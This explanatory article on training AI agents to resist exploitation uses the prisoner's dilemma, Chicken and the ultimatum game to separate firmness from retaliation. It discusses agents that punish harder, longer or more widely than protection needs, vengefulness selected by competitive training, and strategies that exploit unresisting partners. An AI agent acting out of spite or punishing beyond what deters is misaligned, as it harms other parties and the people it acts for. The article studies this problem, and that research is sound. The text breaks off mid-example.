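# Firmness and retaliation in AI systems trained to resist exploitation

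## What firmness and retaliation are, and why they are hard to tell apart

An AI agent is an AI system that acts on someone's behalf, such as by haggling over a price, driving a car through traffic or managing a long contract with another company's agent. In such dealings both sides can gain by cooperating, but either side can often gain more by taking advantage of the other. Exploitation means gaining at another agent's expense by counting on it to keep cooperating or conceding. To protect agents from this, developers can train them to refuse bad terms, stop cooperating with partners who cheat, or punish exploitation.

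Firmness is responding to exploitation so that it does not benefit the exploiter, while doing no more harm than that requires. Retaliation is imposing a loss on another agent in response to what it did, whether or not the loss protects anyone. The two overlap because stopping exploitation usually imposes some loss on the exploiter. The worry is that training for firmness also produces agents that retaliate more harshly, for longer, or against more targets than protection requires.

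### The games

Much of the research uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect. Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, gives these payoffs, in dollars, with player A's first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gets more by defecting, whatever B does. If B cooperates, A gets 5 instead of 3, and if B defects, A gets 1 instead of 0. B faces the same choice, so two self-interested players who meet once end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

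Repeating the game can give players a reason to cooperate, because a player who defects in one round may lose the other's cooperation in later rounds. It helps if neither player knows which round is the last. If both know, neither has a reason to cooperate in that round, so neither has any future cooperation to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

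Axelrod, a political scientist, invited game theorists to submit programs that would play the repeated game against each other. The simplest entry, tit-for-tat, won. It cooperates first, then copies the other player's last move. It won again in a second, larger tournament whose entrants all knew the result of the first. Axelrod had expected a good player to be slow to anger, but he changed his mind after the tournaments. If a defection goes unanswered, the other player may conclude that defecting works, and the longer the pattern runs, the harder it is to break. He also found that successful strategies were forgiving, meaning that they cooperated again after the other side had defected.

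Grim trigger has no forgiveness at all. A player using it cooperates until the first defection, then defects for ever.

As long as nobody defects, a grim trigger player, a tit-for-tat player and a player who cooperates no matter what all make the same moves. A long record of cooperation is therefore very weak evidence of how an agent will treat someone who cheats it. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against OpenAI's model GPT-5.2. When people could chat with the model, fewer than one round in six came after a defection, and only those rounds could help show which strategy a player was using.

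A second kind of game models bargaining. Suppose two agents have $10 to divide, and each gets $2 if they fail to agree. This fallback outcome is called the disagreement point. If one agent proposes to keep $9 and give the other $1, the other gains $1 by refusing. If the offer is $3, refusing costs the refuser $1 and the proposer $5. An agent might still refuse because it hopes for better offers later, dislikes unequal splits, or wants the proposer to end up with less.

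### Why developers want agents that resist exploitation

People exploit cooperative machines, at least in some settings. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues ran nine online experiments for *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), with nearly 2,000 participants according to LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* (2021). Each participant played one game for money, with either an anonymous person or an AI agent that mimicked how people had played.

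The clearest result came from the Trust game. The first player can end the game, leaving both players with 30 points, or trust the second player, who then chooses between 70 points each and 100 for herself with nothing for her partner. Among second players, 75% chose the even split when a human had trusted them, compared with 34% when an AI agent had. Suspicion of the AI does not explain the gap, since 83% of second players had expected the AI to cooperate, compared with 79% who had expected a human to.

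The same pattern showed up in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where 49% cooperated with a human and 36% with an AI. In a game of Reciprocity, where the partner had taken a risk purely out of kindness, 43% returned the kindness of a human and 22% that of an AI, and people who exploited the AI reported feeling less guilty about it. (This last comparison rests on only about 50 people in each group.)

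Karpus and colleagues used a game called Stag Hunt to test whether people simply like beating machines. In this game, a player who defects against a cooperator earns more than her partner but less than if she had cooperated. Cooperation was 86% with humans and 80% with AI, a difference that was not statistically significant. People took advantage of the machine when doing so earned them more money.

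Jurgis Karpus, the study's first author, suggested that if drivers refuse to let a polite self-driving car into traffic, the car might have to become less polite and more aggressive to be of any use.

The finding does not hold everywhere. The original participants were in the United States. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated the Trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan. In the Trust game, 56% of second players repaid an AI's trust and 66% repaid a human's, a difference that could easily be chance. Japanese participants who had exploited an AI averaged 2.5 on a guilt scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 for Americans who had done the same. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), only about 10–20% of participants defected when they expected their partner to cooperate,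 whether they thought the partner was a human or an AI.

Talking also helped in an experiment by Anwar and Georgalos, where people cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49% of rounds when they could not communicate and in 84% when they could chat once before each game. With chat, they cooperated with the model at least as much as with another person. Without it, cooperation broke down in 64% of games, and the human defected first in nearly all of those. The study had no silent games between two humans, so it cannot show that people treat a silent machine worse than a silent person. It does show that many people will take advantage of an agent that opens with cooperation and cannot talk.

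The Cooperative AI Foundation's call for research proposals, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, distinguishes cooperativeness from pure altruism, on the grounds that hardly anyone would deploy an agent that always cooperates in prisoner's dilemmas. The foundation wants agents that reach mutually beneficial outcomes even when "exploiter agents" are present. It also lists punitiveness as a tendency that can support cooperation in one context and contribute to conflict in another.

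### One move, several motives

Suppose A has been cooperating while B defects, so that A gets 0 points each round and B gets 5. If A switches to defection, that one move both protects A, by raising its payoff from 0 to 1, and hurts B, by lowering B's payoff from 5 to 1.

An agent would make this move whether it cared only about its own points, wanted to teach B a lesson, or wanted B to suffer. The record of play is the same in all three cases. Likewise, refusing the 1-dollar offer in the bargaining example gains the refuser 1 dollar and costs the proposer 7.

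A's motive is even harder to identify if B goes back to cooperating and A keeps defecting. A then earns 5 a round instead of 3, while B gets 0 instead of 3. A may be acting on a grudge, but it may just as well be exploiting B out of greed. In the plain prisoner's dilemma, defecting always earns a player more in the current round, so no single defection can show that the player was willing to give something up to make the other lose.

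Deterrent punishment, spite and vengefulness differ in motive. Deterrent punishment means imposing a loss because the punisher expects it to change future conduct. Spite means valuing the frustration of others' preferences for its own sake, at least under some conditions. Vengefulness is a form of spite in which someone values harm to those believed to have done wrong.

The definitions of spite and vengefulness follow those of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to prevent extreme suffering from conflicts between advanced AI systems. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton call an agent vengeful if it intrinsically values harming those it thinks have wronged it or broken a norm. They distinguish this from punishing norm violations for instrumental reasons.

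Taylor, in *Measurement Research Agenda*, adds that an AI system has a preference for an outcome only if it chooses actions that it believes make the outcome more likely, across a wide range of contexts, including ones unlike its training. By that standard, one harsh reply in one game does not show that a system is vengeful. Taylor uses "punitiveness" for the tendency to impose disproportionately large punishments. The term applies whatever the motive, so a punitive agent may want to cause harm, or it may want to deter and misjudge how much punishment that takes. One of Taylor's open questions is under what conditions training a model to resist exploitation makes it more punitive.

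The motive for punishment matters because agents that behave alike in some situations will behave differently in others. An agent that punishes to deter has no reason to continue once there is nobody left to deter, but a vengeful agent still does. Macé and colleagues add that an agent which values the other side's losses finds a fight less bad and a victory more rewarding, so it is more likely to choose a destructive conflict over a settlement. They want agents to punish uncooperative behaviour sometimes, but they say that good tests for telling this apart from spite still have to be developed. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) also lists vengefulness among the traits that competitive training could select for.

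### Pulling the motives apart

Two changes to the game make firmness and retaliation easier to tell apart. The first is to add a separate penalty, as some environments for training learning agents do, that lets a player give up some of its own payoff to reduce another player's. The player gets nothing back directly, so self-protection in the current round can't explain why it uses the penalty. The second is to change the circumstances so that deterrence is impossible but the harm remains.

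Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, combined the two in an experiment on people. Participants entrusted money to a trustee, who could return half of it, a quarter or nothing. Participants could then spend up to 5 Swiss francs on a penalty, and every 0.10 francs spent took 0.20 from the trustee. In some games the trustee would get a message about the penalty. In others the trustee lost the money but would never find out that anyone had punished him. In another set of games, a computer decided how much to return, so the trustee was not to blame.

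Each motive predicts a different pattern. The table shows when a person with that motive should punish unfair returns more than fair ones.

| Motive | Trustee will learn of the penalty | Trustee will never learn of it | A computer made the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Yes | No | No |
| Retribution | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dislike of the payoffs themselves (generalised spite, aversion to inequality) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

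The 111 men who played the punisher spent more on penalties for unfair trustees even when the penalty was hidden. They also punished deliberate unfairness more than the same outcome from a computer, so dislike of the payoffs cannot be the whole explanation. Since a hidden penalty brings the punisher nothing, he has reason to buy it only if he would rather see a cheat lose two francs than keep one franc himself.

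Deterrence mattered as well: across the group, people punished more often, and spent more, when the trustee would hear about it.

The participants' own reports would not have revealed this. They rated retribution as a weak motive, averaging 1.75 on a five-point scale, and these ratings were essentially uncorrelated with how much they punished for retribution. Their ratings of deterrence did correlate with their behaviour. A punisher's own explanation is therefore poor evidence about retribution, the motive that matters most here.

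### Three questions for any response

The distinctions so far come down to three questions that one can put to any response to exploitation, by a person or a machine.

1. Is it larger than needed to remove the gain?
2. Does it stop when the conduct stops?
3. Does it persist when it can deter nobody?

The payoff table helps in judging the size of a response. Defecting once against a cooperator gains B 2 points (5 instead of 3). If A plays tit-for-tat and B goes straight back to cooperating, B gets 0 in the next round instead of 3. B ends up a point worse off overall, which is enough to remove the incentive to defect. Under grim trigger, B can never again get more than 1 point a round, so after ten rounds B has lost at least 20 points over a gain of 2. The response needed depends on the circumstances, though. If A notices only half of B's defections, a one-round reply takes only 1.5 points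 from B on average, and B again gains by defecting. Harm to anyone other than the exploiter also counts towards the size of a response, and protection will seldom require it.

How long a punishment lasts, or whether it stops at all, is hard to interpret without knowing what the other side did in the meantime. In the experiment by Anwar and Georgalos, GPT-5.2 without chat answered a defection with 2.4 rounds of defection on average, and in roughly six cases out of ten it kept defecting until the game ended. People punished for between 0.5 and 1.5 rounds. These figures make the model look unforgiving, but tit-for-tat was the best description of about 90% of its play in those games. A strategy of always defecting fitted 40% of the people, and an agent that copies a persistent defector will also defect to the end.

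Punishing when it can deter nobody is the best evidence that an agent is vengeful, but it isn't proof. A reputation for always punishing may deter people in advance, so a penalty in the last round that looks pointless can be part of a policy that was useful earlier. An agent may also have learned a crude rule, "penalise defectors", and apply it where it has no use, without valuing the harm. To distinguish these cases, a tester has to vary one circumstance at a time: whether anyone will learn of the punishment, whether the offender can act again, and whether a milder response would protect the agent equally well.

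## How strong and how forgiving a response must be

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, one can calculate how strong a response to exploitation has to be. As before, each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The strength required depends on how much the players care about later rounds. Game theorists express this with a discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value of a point in the next round compared with a point now. δ can also stand for the chance that there will be a next round, in which case a δ of 0.9 means the game lasts ten rounds on average.

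### What a harsher threat buys

Suppose B faces a grim trigger player, who will defect for ever after B's first defection. If B always cooperates, it earns 3 a round, which adds up to

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

If B defects now, it gets 5. From then on the best it can do is to defect as well, for 1 a round, so its total is 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

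Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so grim trigger deters B when δ is at least 1/2.

Against tit-for-tat, B can limit its punishment by defecting once and then going straight back to cooperating. It gains 2 points now and loses 3 in the next round, after which both players cooperate again. Because the loss comes one round later, it counts for 3δ, so B is deterred only when 3δ ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 2/3. Defecting forever would earn B the same payoffs as against grim trigger, so a δ of 1/2 is enough to deter that. *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory* (Axelrod, 2000) gives a general formula for when a player can do no better against tit-for-tat than to play tit-for-tat itself, and with these payoffs it also gives 2/3.

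A could also choose a response in between, defecting for a fixed number of rounds and then going back to cooperating. During those rounds, B's best reply is to defect too, and B loses 2 points in each. Two rounds are enough if 2δ + 2δ² ≥ 2, which holds when δ is at least about 0.62.

| Response to one defection | Lowest δ at which it deters | Average length of such a game | B's loss when δ = 0.9 |
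|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat, B returns to cooperation at once | 0.67 | 3 rounds | 2.7 |
| Two rounds of mutual defection | 0.62 | 2.6 rounds | 3.4 |
| Three rounds of mutual defection | 0.54 | 2.2 rounds | 4.9 |
| Grim trigger | 0.50 | 2 rounds | 18 |

The harsher threat therefore makes cooperation possible in very short games, averaging between two and three rounds. Three rounds of punishment already achieve most of this gain. No threat works when δ is below 1/2, because B can always get 1 point a round by defecting, and grim trigger already limits B to that.

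In longer games, the extra severity is useless against an opponent who knows the rules and can calculate. When δ is 0.9, B already loses more than it gains under tit-for-tat. Under grim trigger B loses far more, but the punisher also loses 18 points, because both players then earn 1 a round instead of 3.

Real opponents often don't know how a strategy will respond to defection. Axelrod points out that grim trigger could not announce its threat in his computer tournaments, so programs that tried an occasional defection set off its endless punishment without warning. It came 7th of 14 entries in the first tournament and 52nd of 62 in the second, where it did worst of the 39 entries that never defected first. These exact ranks are hard to check because only a report survives from the first tournament and the final code for the second is missing (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025). But the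 poor result is easy enough to explain, because the threat helps only if the other side learns of it before defecting.

### How much an agent can forgive

A response can also be milder than tit-for-tat. Suppose A answers each defection by cooperating with probability q, and otherwise defects once. A single defection still gains B 2 points, but now it costs 3 points only with probability 1 − q. If B is very patient, so that δ is close to 1, defecting doesn't pay as long as

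3(1 − q) ≥ 2, which means q ≤ 1/3.

If B always defected instead, it would get 5 whenever A forgave and 1 whenever A didn't, for an average of 1 + 4q a round. With q at 1/3, that is 2.33, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating.

So A can forgive a third of defections, and B still gains nothing by defecting. At exactly one third B breaks even, so a careful designer would choose a slightly lower number. For less patient players the limit is q ≤ 1 − 2/(3δ), which lets A forgive about 26% of defections when δ is 0.9 and none when δ is 2/3.

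Forgiveness has to be unpredictable. If A forgave defections on a fixed schedule, B could time its defections for when it knew A would forgive.

The bound makes A unexploitable in the sense that B can't do better by exploiting A than by cooperating with it. A can still lose points to opponents that defect whatever happens, because they are badly designed or don't learn. Against such an opponent, tit-for-tat earns 1 a round after the first round. A player with q at 1/3 averages only 0.67, and the defector's average rises from 1 to 2.33.

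Missed defections have the same effect as forgiven ones. If A notices only 80% of B's defections, B's expected loss falls to 0.8 × 3(1 − q), and A can forgive only one in six of those it notices. If A notices fewer than two thirds, a one-round response isn't enough even with no forgiveness, and A has to punish for longer. At 50%, for example, if A responds with two rounds of defection and B has returned to cooperation, B loses 3 points on average, which again exceeds its gain of 2. A longer punishment that would be excessive in an agent that notices every defection can therefore be firm in one that misses many.

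### What mistakes do to tit-for-tat

So far every defection has been deliberate. Real agents also make mistakes, for example when a message arrives late or a program sends the wrong order. Researchers model these mistakes as noise, a small probability that a player's move is the opposite of what the player intended.

Noise is very bad for two tit-for-tat players. Suppose both are cooperating and A defects by mistake. In the next round, B copies the defection while A copies B's earlier cooperation. They swap moves in the round after that and keep alternating. Each now averages 2.5 points a round, scoring 5 when it defects and 0 when it cooperates.

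This continues until someone makes another mistake. If a player who was due to defect cooperates by accident, the pair returns to mutual cooperation. If a player who was due to cooperate defects by accident, they fall into mutual defection, and a further mistake is needed to get them back to alternating. The two kinds of mistake are equally likely, so over a long game the players spend half their time alternating, a quarter cooperating and a quarter defecting. Their average payoff is

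½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 3 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25.

Two players who chose each move by tossing a coin would score exactly the same. Making mistakes rarer only delays the decline and doesn't raise the long-run average. With a 1% chance of a mistake per move, the first one comes after about 50 rounds.

In such a feud, each player responds proportionately, answering one defection with one defection. But the total harm from a single mistake has no fixed limit, because each player treats the other's punishment as a new offence. An agent can therefore pass a test of how severely it retaliates in one round and still take part in a very long conflict.

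Grim trigger does even worse. After one mistake both players defect permanently, apart from further mistakes, and earn little more than 1 a round.

### Generous and contrite versions

Generous tit-for-tat repairs the problem with the forgiveness probability q. Frozen Evolution, a textbook on evolution, traces it to Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund's work of 1992 and puts its rate of forgiveness at 30%, just under the bound of one third. (Others credit Per Molander, who analysed the strategy in 1985.)

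After a mistake, each reply now has a chance q of ending the retaliation. When q is 1/4, one accidental defection leads to an average of three more before cooperation resumes. The table shows the long-run average payoff for two players with the same q, calculated only from the game's payoffs and the mistake rate.

| Forgiveness q | 1% mistakes | 5% mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (tit-for-tat) | 2.25 | 2.25 |
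| 0.10 | 2.91 | 2.67 |
| 0.25 | 2.96 | 2.82 |
| 1 (always cooperate) | 2.99 | 2.95 |

When mistakes are rare, a little forgiveness recovers most of what tit-for-tat loses. At a 1% mistake rate, forgiving one defection in ten recovers nearly 90% of it. Mistakes also slightly lower the limit on forgiveness, because a player that means to punish will sometimes cooperate by accident. At a 5% mistake rate, a patient player can forgive at most about 29% of defections, so the table's values of 0.10 and 0.25 are still within the limit.

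Strict retaliation can be useful in a population full of defectors and become a handicap once they have gone. Discover magazine reported that, in Nowak and Sigmund's research, nice strategies could not establish themselves without help from less nice ones, which then disappeared.

Under contrite tit-for-tat, a player who defects by mistake accepts the other player's retaliation without retaliating in turn. If A defects by accident, B defects in the next round while A cooperates, and both cooperate from then on. Each player gets 5 points over the two rounds instead of 6, so each loses 1 point, compared with about 2 under generous tit-for-tat with q at 1/4.

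Contrition also concedes nothing to deliberate cheats, since the injured player still punishes every defection. But it works only if the player at fault knows it was at fault. If B misreads A's cooperation as a defection and retaliates, A sees an unprovoked attack and strikes back, and the feud begins as before.

Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared generous and contrite tit-for-tat using tournaments, simulated evolution and theory. Generous tit-for-tat did very well when the other players had not adapted to noise. When they had, contrite tit-for-tat did even better, because it restored cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation. They also tested Pavlov, a strategy that changes its move whenever the last payoff was low, and found that it wasn't robust.

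People also react badly to strict reciprocity under noise. In *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar describe experiments in which mistakes reduced cooperation when a person's partner followed tit-for-tat. They recommend generosity as the remedy.

### Agents that try to work out intentions

Generous tit-for-tat forgives defections at random, without distinguishing deliberate ones from accidents. An agent that could tell them apart should be able to forgive accidents freely and punish only deliberate defections.

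Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, built an agent of this kind for the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used here. Each intended move flips with a fixed probability ε, which the agent knows. The agent estimates what its partner meant to do, learns how the partner tends to react, and plans several rounds ahead. It chooses moves partly for their payoff and partly for what they reveal about the partner. A comparison agent uses the same method but treats every move it observes as intended, so it cannot represent a partner that meant to cooperate but defected by mistake.

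Suppose an agent sees its partner defect once after a round of mutual cooperation. Let ε be the probability that a move is a mistake, and let p be the agent's estimate, before the defection, of the probability that its partner means to cooperate. The partner either meant to cooperate and slipped, which has probability εp, or meant to defect and did so, which has probability (1 − ε)(1 − p). An accident is more likely when p is greater than 1 − ε. If 10% of moves are mistakes, the agent forgives only if it was already more than 90% confident in its partner, and this threshold rises as mistakes become rarer.

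Mahadew and Shock's main proposition extends this to a window of h rounds. The agent compares the hypothesis that its partner meant to cooperate in all h rounds with the hypothesis that it meant to defect in all of them. The largest number of defections that it will attribute to accident is

k* = ½ × (h + ln[pʰ/(1 − pʰ)] / ln[(1 − ε)/ε]), rounded down.

If both hypotheses start out equally likely, the logarithm in the numerator is zero, and the agent forgives up to half of the moves in the window. This limit rises with the agent's prior trust in the partner. The quantity pʰ is the chance that the partner's goodwill lasts through the whole window, and it shrinks as the window gets longer.

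Mahadew and Shock ran each condition 30 times for 5,000 rounds. Two copies of the agent, planning five rounds ahead, gave these results:

| Mistake rate | Learned p | p⁵ | Defections forgiven in five rounds | Rounds of mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.954 | 0.79 | 2 | 80% |
| 10% | 0.907 | 0.61 | 2 | 60% |
| 15% | 0.761 | 0.26 | 2 | 25% |

Some of this decline is unavoidable, because even two players who always meant to cooperate would both do so in only 90%, 81% and 72% of rounds at these mistake rates. The rest comes from a breakdown in trust.

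The agents fail because hostile intentions become common, not because they mistake accidents for hostility. At all three mistake rates they forgive two defections in five rounds. Even with 15% mistakes, a partner with consistently good intentions would stay within that limit 97.3% of the time, and a consistently hostile one only 2.7%. The hostility starts when an accident pushes one agent's trust below the threshold and that agent decides to defect. The other agent correctly infers that the defection was deliberate and retaliates. Both then learn that cooperation tends not to last, so p falls and the next accident is more likely to start another feud.

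The same agent showed no such sudden collapse against tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat may defect after an accident, but it doesn't become quicker to defect from then on, so the agent can learn how it behaves and rely on it.

The contrast is real but smaller than this description suggests. In the shorter runs that Mahadew and Shock used to tune the agents, mutual cooperation with tit-for-tat was 82%, 63% and 38% at mistake rates of 5%, 10% and 15%. Between two copies of the agent, it was 82%, 74% and 37%. Cooperation between copies fell less at first and then more steeply, and in the full-length runs it ended lower still.

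Two further results suggest that the spiral can be prevented. With 15% mistakes, copies that started with no particular expectation cooperated in 26% of rounds, while copies that started out expecting reciprocity cooperated in 71%, almost the maximum possible. In the tuning runs with 5% mistakes, copies that updated their model of the partner every 50 rounds reached 82% mutual cooperation. Copies that updated it every five rounds reached 16%, because with such frequent updates a short run of mistakes can look like a change in the partner's character.

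Mahadew and Shock describe the collapse as a consequence of accurate inference. Each agent does correctly infer what the other currently intends, but it lacks some relevant information. The model tracks what both players meant to do, so an agent whose own move misfired has no record that this error caused its partner's hostility. Contrite tit-for-tat stores that information and ends the cycle of retaliation after one round, without estimating anyone's intentions.

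The agents also assume that their partner's way of reacting is fixed, which is false when the partner is learning too. They know the exact mistake rate, which an agent outside the laboratory would have to estimate.

### Formal requirements

Several researchers have tried to define in general terms what makes an agent both cooperative and hard to exploit. These definitions matter because a developer who trains or selects agents to satisfy one will get whatever degree of harshness it allows.

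Hutter (2023), in *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proposes three properties:

- A strategy is self-cooperating if two copies of it average close to 3 points a round, falling short only by an amount proportional to the mistake rate. A single mistake may then cause only a limited number of defections.
- It is cooperation-inducing if an opponent who plays as profitably as possible against it ends up giving it close to 3 points a round, in the same sense.
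- It is adaptive if it earns nearly as much as possible against every opponent in some set of simple strategies.

Tit-for-tat is cooperation-inducing but not self-cooperating, because of its feuds. The generous and contrite versions have both properties. None of the three is adaptive, since they all keep cooperating with a player who cooperates no matter what, when they could earn 5 a round by defecting. To be adaptive, an agent must therefore exploit anyone who doesn't resist.

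Hutter also offers an alternative to forgiving a fixed share of defections. The strategy, called Longterm TFT, counts how often its opponent defects after it has cooperated. It keeps cooperating unless that number is significantly higher than mistakes would explain, in which case it plays ordinary tit-for-tat, its harshest response. With 5% mistakes, 100 cooperative moves would produce an average of 5 such defections, and the strategy tolerates up to 9. After 10,000 moves the average is 500, and it tolerates up to 543. An opponent can therefore get away with some deliberate defections, but their share of all moves shrinks towards zero as evidence accumulates.

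No strategy can be cooperation-inducing and also adapt to every opponent that remembers one round, because some of those opponents are extortionate, meaning that the most profitable reply to them leaves the agent with less than 3. Hutter's final strategy adapts to its opponent but returns to Longterm TFT if the opponent starts averaging significantly more than 3. It has all three properties if extortionate opponents are excluded. Although its harshest response to extortion is this forgiving form of tit-for-tat, it scored higher than the best earlier strategies against a library of 239 opponents at every noise level Hutter tested, from 0% to 10%.

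DiGiovanni and Tewari (2021), in *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games*, define exploitation for repeated games in general. Their fair division of the gains is the one that makes the smaller of the two players' gains as large as possible. An opponent with a fixed strategy and limited memory is exploitative if the agent can't get close to its fair payoff even with the best possible reply, and the opponent would earn more than its own fair payoff against an agent that played safe. An algorithm is non-exploitable if every such opponent averages no more than its fair payoff against it in the long run.

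Their example is the game of Chicken, in which each player can yield or insist. If both yield, they get 0.5 each. If only one insists, it gets 1 and the other gets 0.25. If both insist, they get nothing. A learner that always plays its best reply will yield to an opponent who always insists, so the bully gets 1 and the learner 0.25. The fair solution is to take turns insisting, which gives each player an average of 0.625.

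An agent can be firm without adding any punishment by sticking to its half of the turn-taking whatever the other does. The bully then averages 0.5, less than it would get by taking turns, so it no longer gains from bullying. While the bullying lasts, the agent averages only 0.125, half of what it would get by yielding.

DiGiovanni and Tewari designed an algorithm, LAFF, that switches between several ways of playing and falls back on enforcing the fair solution when it detects exploitation. They proved that it is non-exploitable whenever a fair solution can be enforced. They also compared it with seven other algorithms across 11 games with payoffs between 0 and 1. In the second player's role, the bullying algorithm averaged 0.85 against a simple learner and 0.61 against LAFF. Resisting lowered the resister's own payoff here too, since LAFF averaged 0.55 against the bully and the learner averaged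 0.68. Of the eight algorithms, LAFF itself earned the most against LAFF.

The definition of non-exploitability limits how much an exploiter can earn but guarantees it no minimum. DiGiovanni and Tewari add restraint in the design of their algorithm, LAFF, which uses what they call the least harsh punishment that will enforce the fair solution. They set the punishment's length by dividing the gain from cheating, plus a small safety margin, by the loss in each round of punishment, and rounding up. This gives zero rounds in Chicken and two in the prisoner's dilemma. In the latter, the gain is 2 and the loss from falling from 3 to 1 is also 2, so the margin raises the result just above 1, which rounds up to 2.

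Two rounds of punishment is more than is needed to deter a patient opponent. LAFF stops punishing only after the opponent has cooperated for two rounds in a row, and during those rounds the opponent gets 0 instead of 1. An opponent that defects once therefore gains 2 points and loses 6, when losing the 3 points that tit-for-tat takes would have been enough to deter it.

LAFF also punishes some opponents who aren't exploiting anyone, because one of its modes responds to a shortfall in its own payoff whether or not the other player benefits. DiGiovanni and Tewari acknowledge that punishment is strategically necessary only when the opponent gains from its behaviour. An incompetent partner who lowers both players' payoffs has no incentive to continue, so punishment isn't needed to deter it.

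A response must also be forgiving enough for a partner to learn what is expected. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) describes a game in which Alice and Bob share a goal, but Alice has to work out which of two actions Bob expects. She gets 2 a round if she guesses right, but after one wrong guess Bob switches permanently to a safe action and she gets 1. She can't learn what Bob expects without risking that mistake, so however skilled she is, her best average across the two cases is 1.5.

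Loftin and Oliehoek call a strategy flexible, roughly, if a partner who settles on a new way of playing will learn within a bounded time what that way of playing earns in the long run, whatever happened earlier. They assume that partners are flexible, but flexibility would also work as a requirement for an agent. It rules out permanent grudges and grudges that grow longer as the game goes on. They proved that a partner whose reactions keep slowing down in this second way can defeat any learner.

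These requirements limit harshness to very different degrees:

| Requirement | What it rules out | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Non-exploitable | Letting an exploiter earn more than its fair payoff | Punishment of any size and length |
| Cooperation-inducing | Making cooperation a poor reply | Any treatment of opponents who don't find the best reply |
| Self-cooperating | Long feuds between copies after a mistake | Any treatment of agents that aren't copies |
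| Adaptive | Grudges that cost the agent points | Harm that is free or profitable |
| Flexible | Grudges without a time limit | Severe punishment within the limit |

Existing strategies make use of these gaps. Omega TFT, a strong tournament entry, defects for the rest of the game once its opponent's moves look too random, so a confused opponent gets the same permanent punishment as a malicious one. Hutter still counts it as cooperation-inducing. Other strategies recognise copies of themselves by an agreed pattern of opening moves and cooperate only with players who know it. Such a strategy can be perfectly self-cooperating and still be hostile to everyone else.

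Adaptiveness looks like the most reliable limit on retaliation, because an agent that maximises its points will give up a feud that loses it points. How well this works depends on the measure of success. A common measure, external regret, compares an agent's payoff with what it could have earned if the opponent's moves had stayed the same. After 100 rounds of mutual cooperation with tit-for-tat, an agent has 300 points, but by this measure it should have defected throughout and collected 500. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that accounts for the opponent's reactions. This removes the false incentive to defect, but the agent is still minimising only its own regret, which doesn't include the other side's losses.

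A penalty for harming the other player is still missing. One could require an agent to choose, from the strategies that make exploitation unprofitable, the one that takes the fewest points from an opponent who has defected. For a one-round response in the prisoner's dilemma, this gives generous tit-for-tat with q equal to 1 − 2/(3δ), or one third for a very patient opponent. The defector then loses, on average, the 2 points it gained by defecting, and protection doesn't require taking more.

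## Refusing unfair terms in bargaining

In bargaining, an agent can often protect itself by turning down the deal, without any separate punishment. The standard way to study this is the ultimatum game, in which one player, the proposer, suggests how to split $10 and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses. They play only once, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing.

If the proposer offers $1 of the $10, refusing costs the responder $1 and the proposer $9. A responder who wants only money will accept, since the offer is final, and a proposer who expects this will offer $1. Refusing therefore protects a responder only if proposers know or suspect that low offers tend to fail.

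People sometimes refuse unfair offers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI safety, gives typical acceptance rates in *Ultimatum Game* (2016): 96% for an offer of $5, 79% for $4, 45% for $3, 27% for $2 and 20% for $1. The rates vary between groups. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* describes an experiment in which almost half of a group of Kenyan farmers refused an offer of 30% of the money.

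It is hard to say whether these refusals are firmness or retaliation. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025) modelled responders who care about both players' payoffs and about acting morally. In their model, a responder turns down positive offers if and only if it is at least slightly spiteful, so moral concerns alone never produce a refusal. But the responder in such a model decides after the offer arrives. If proposers adjust their offers to how responders usually behave, a responder with no spite has a reason to build a reputation for refusing.

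People also care about what the proposer could have done. Yudkowsky cites work by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher in which responders were far more likely to accept $2 when the rules stopped the proposer from offering more. Deterrence and vengefulness can each explain this, but a simple dislike of unequal outcomes can't, because the amounts are the same.

### Refusing some of the time

The simplest firm policy is to accept $5 or more and refuse everything else. A proposer who knows this can't do better than offering $5. But the policy is very fragile, because if the proposer honestly thinks $4.99 is fair, both players get nothing.

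Yudkowsky suggested a milder approach in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). His example is a prisoner's dilemma that A and B play four times, with the same payoffs as before except that mutual defection gives 2 points each. The players can read each other's source code, so they can make binding agreements about how to play all four rounds. Cooperating throughout gives them 12 each, which A considers fair. If they can't agree, they defect throughout and get 8 each.

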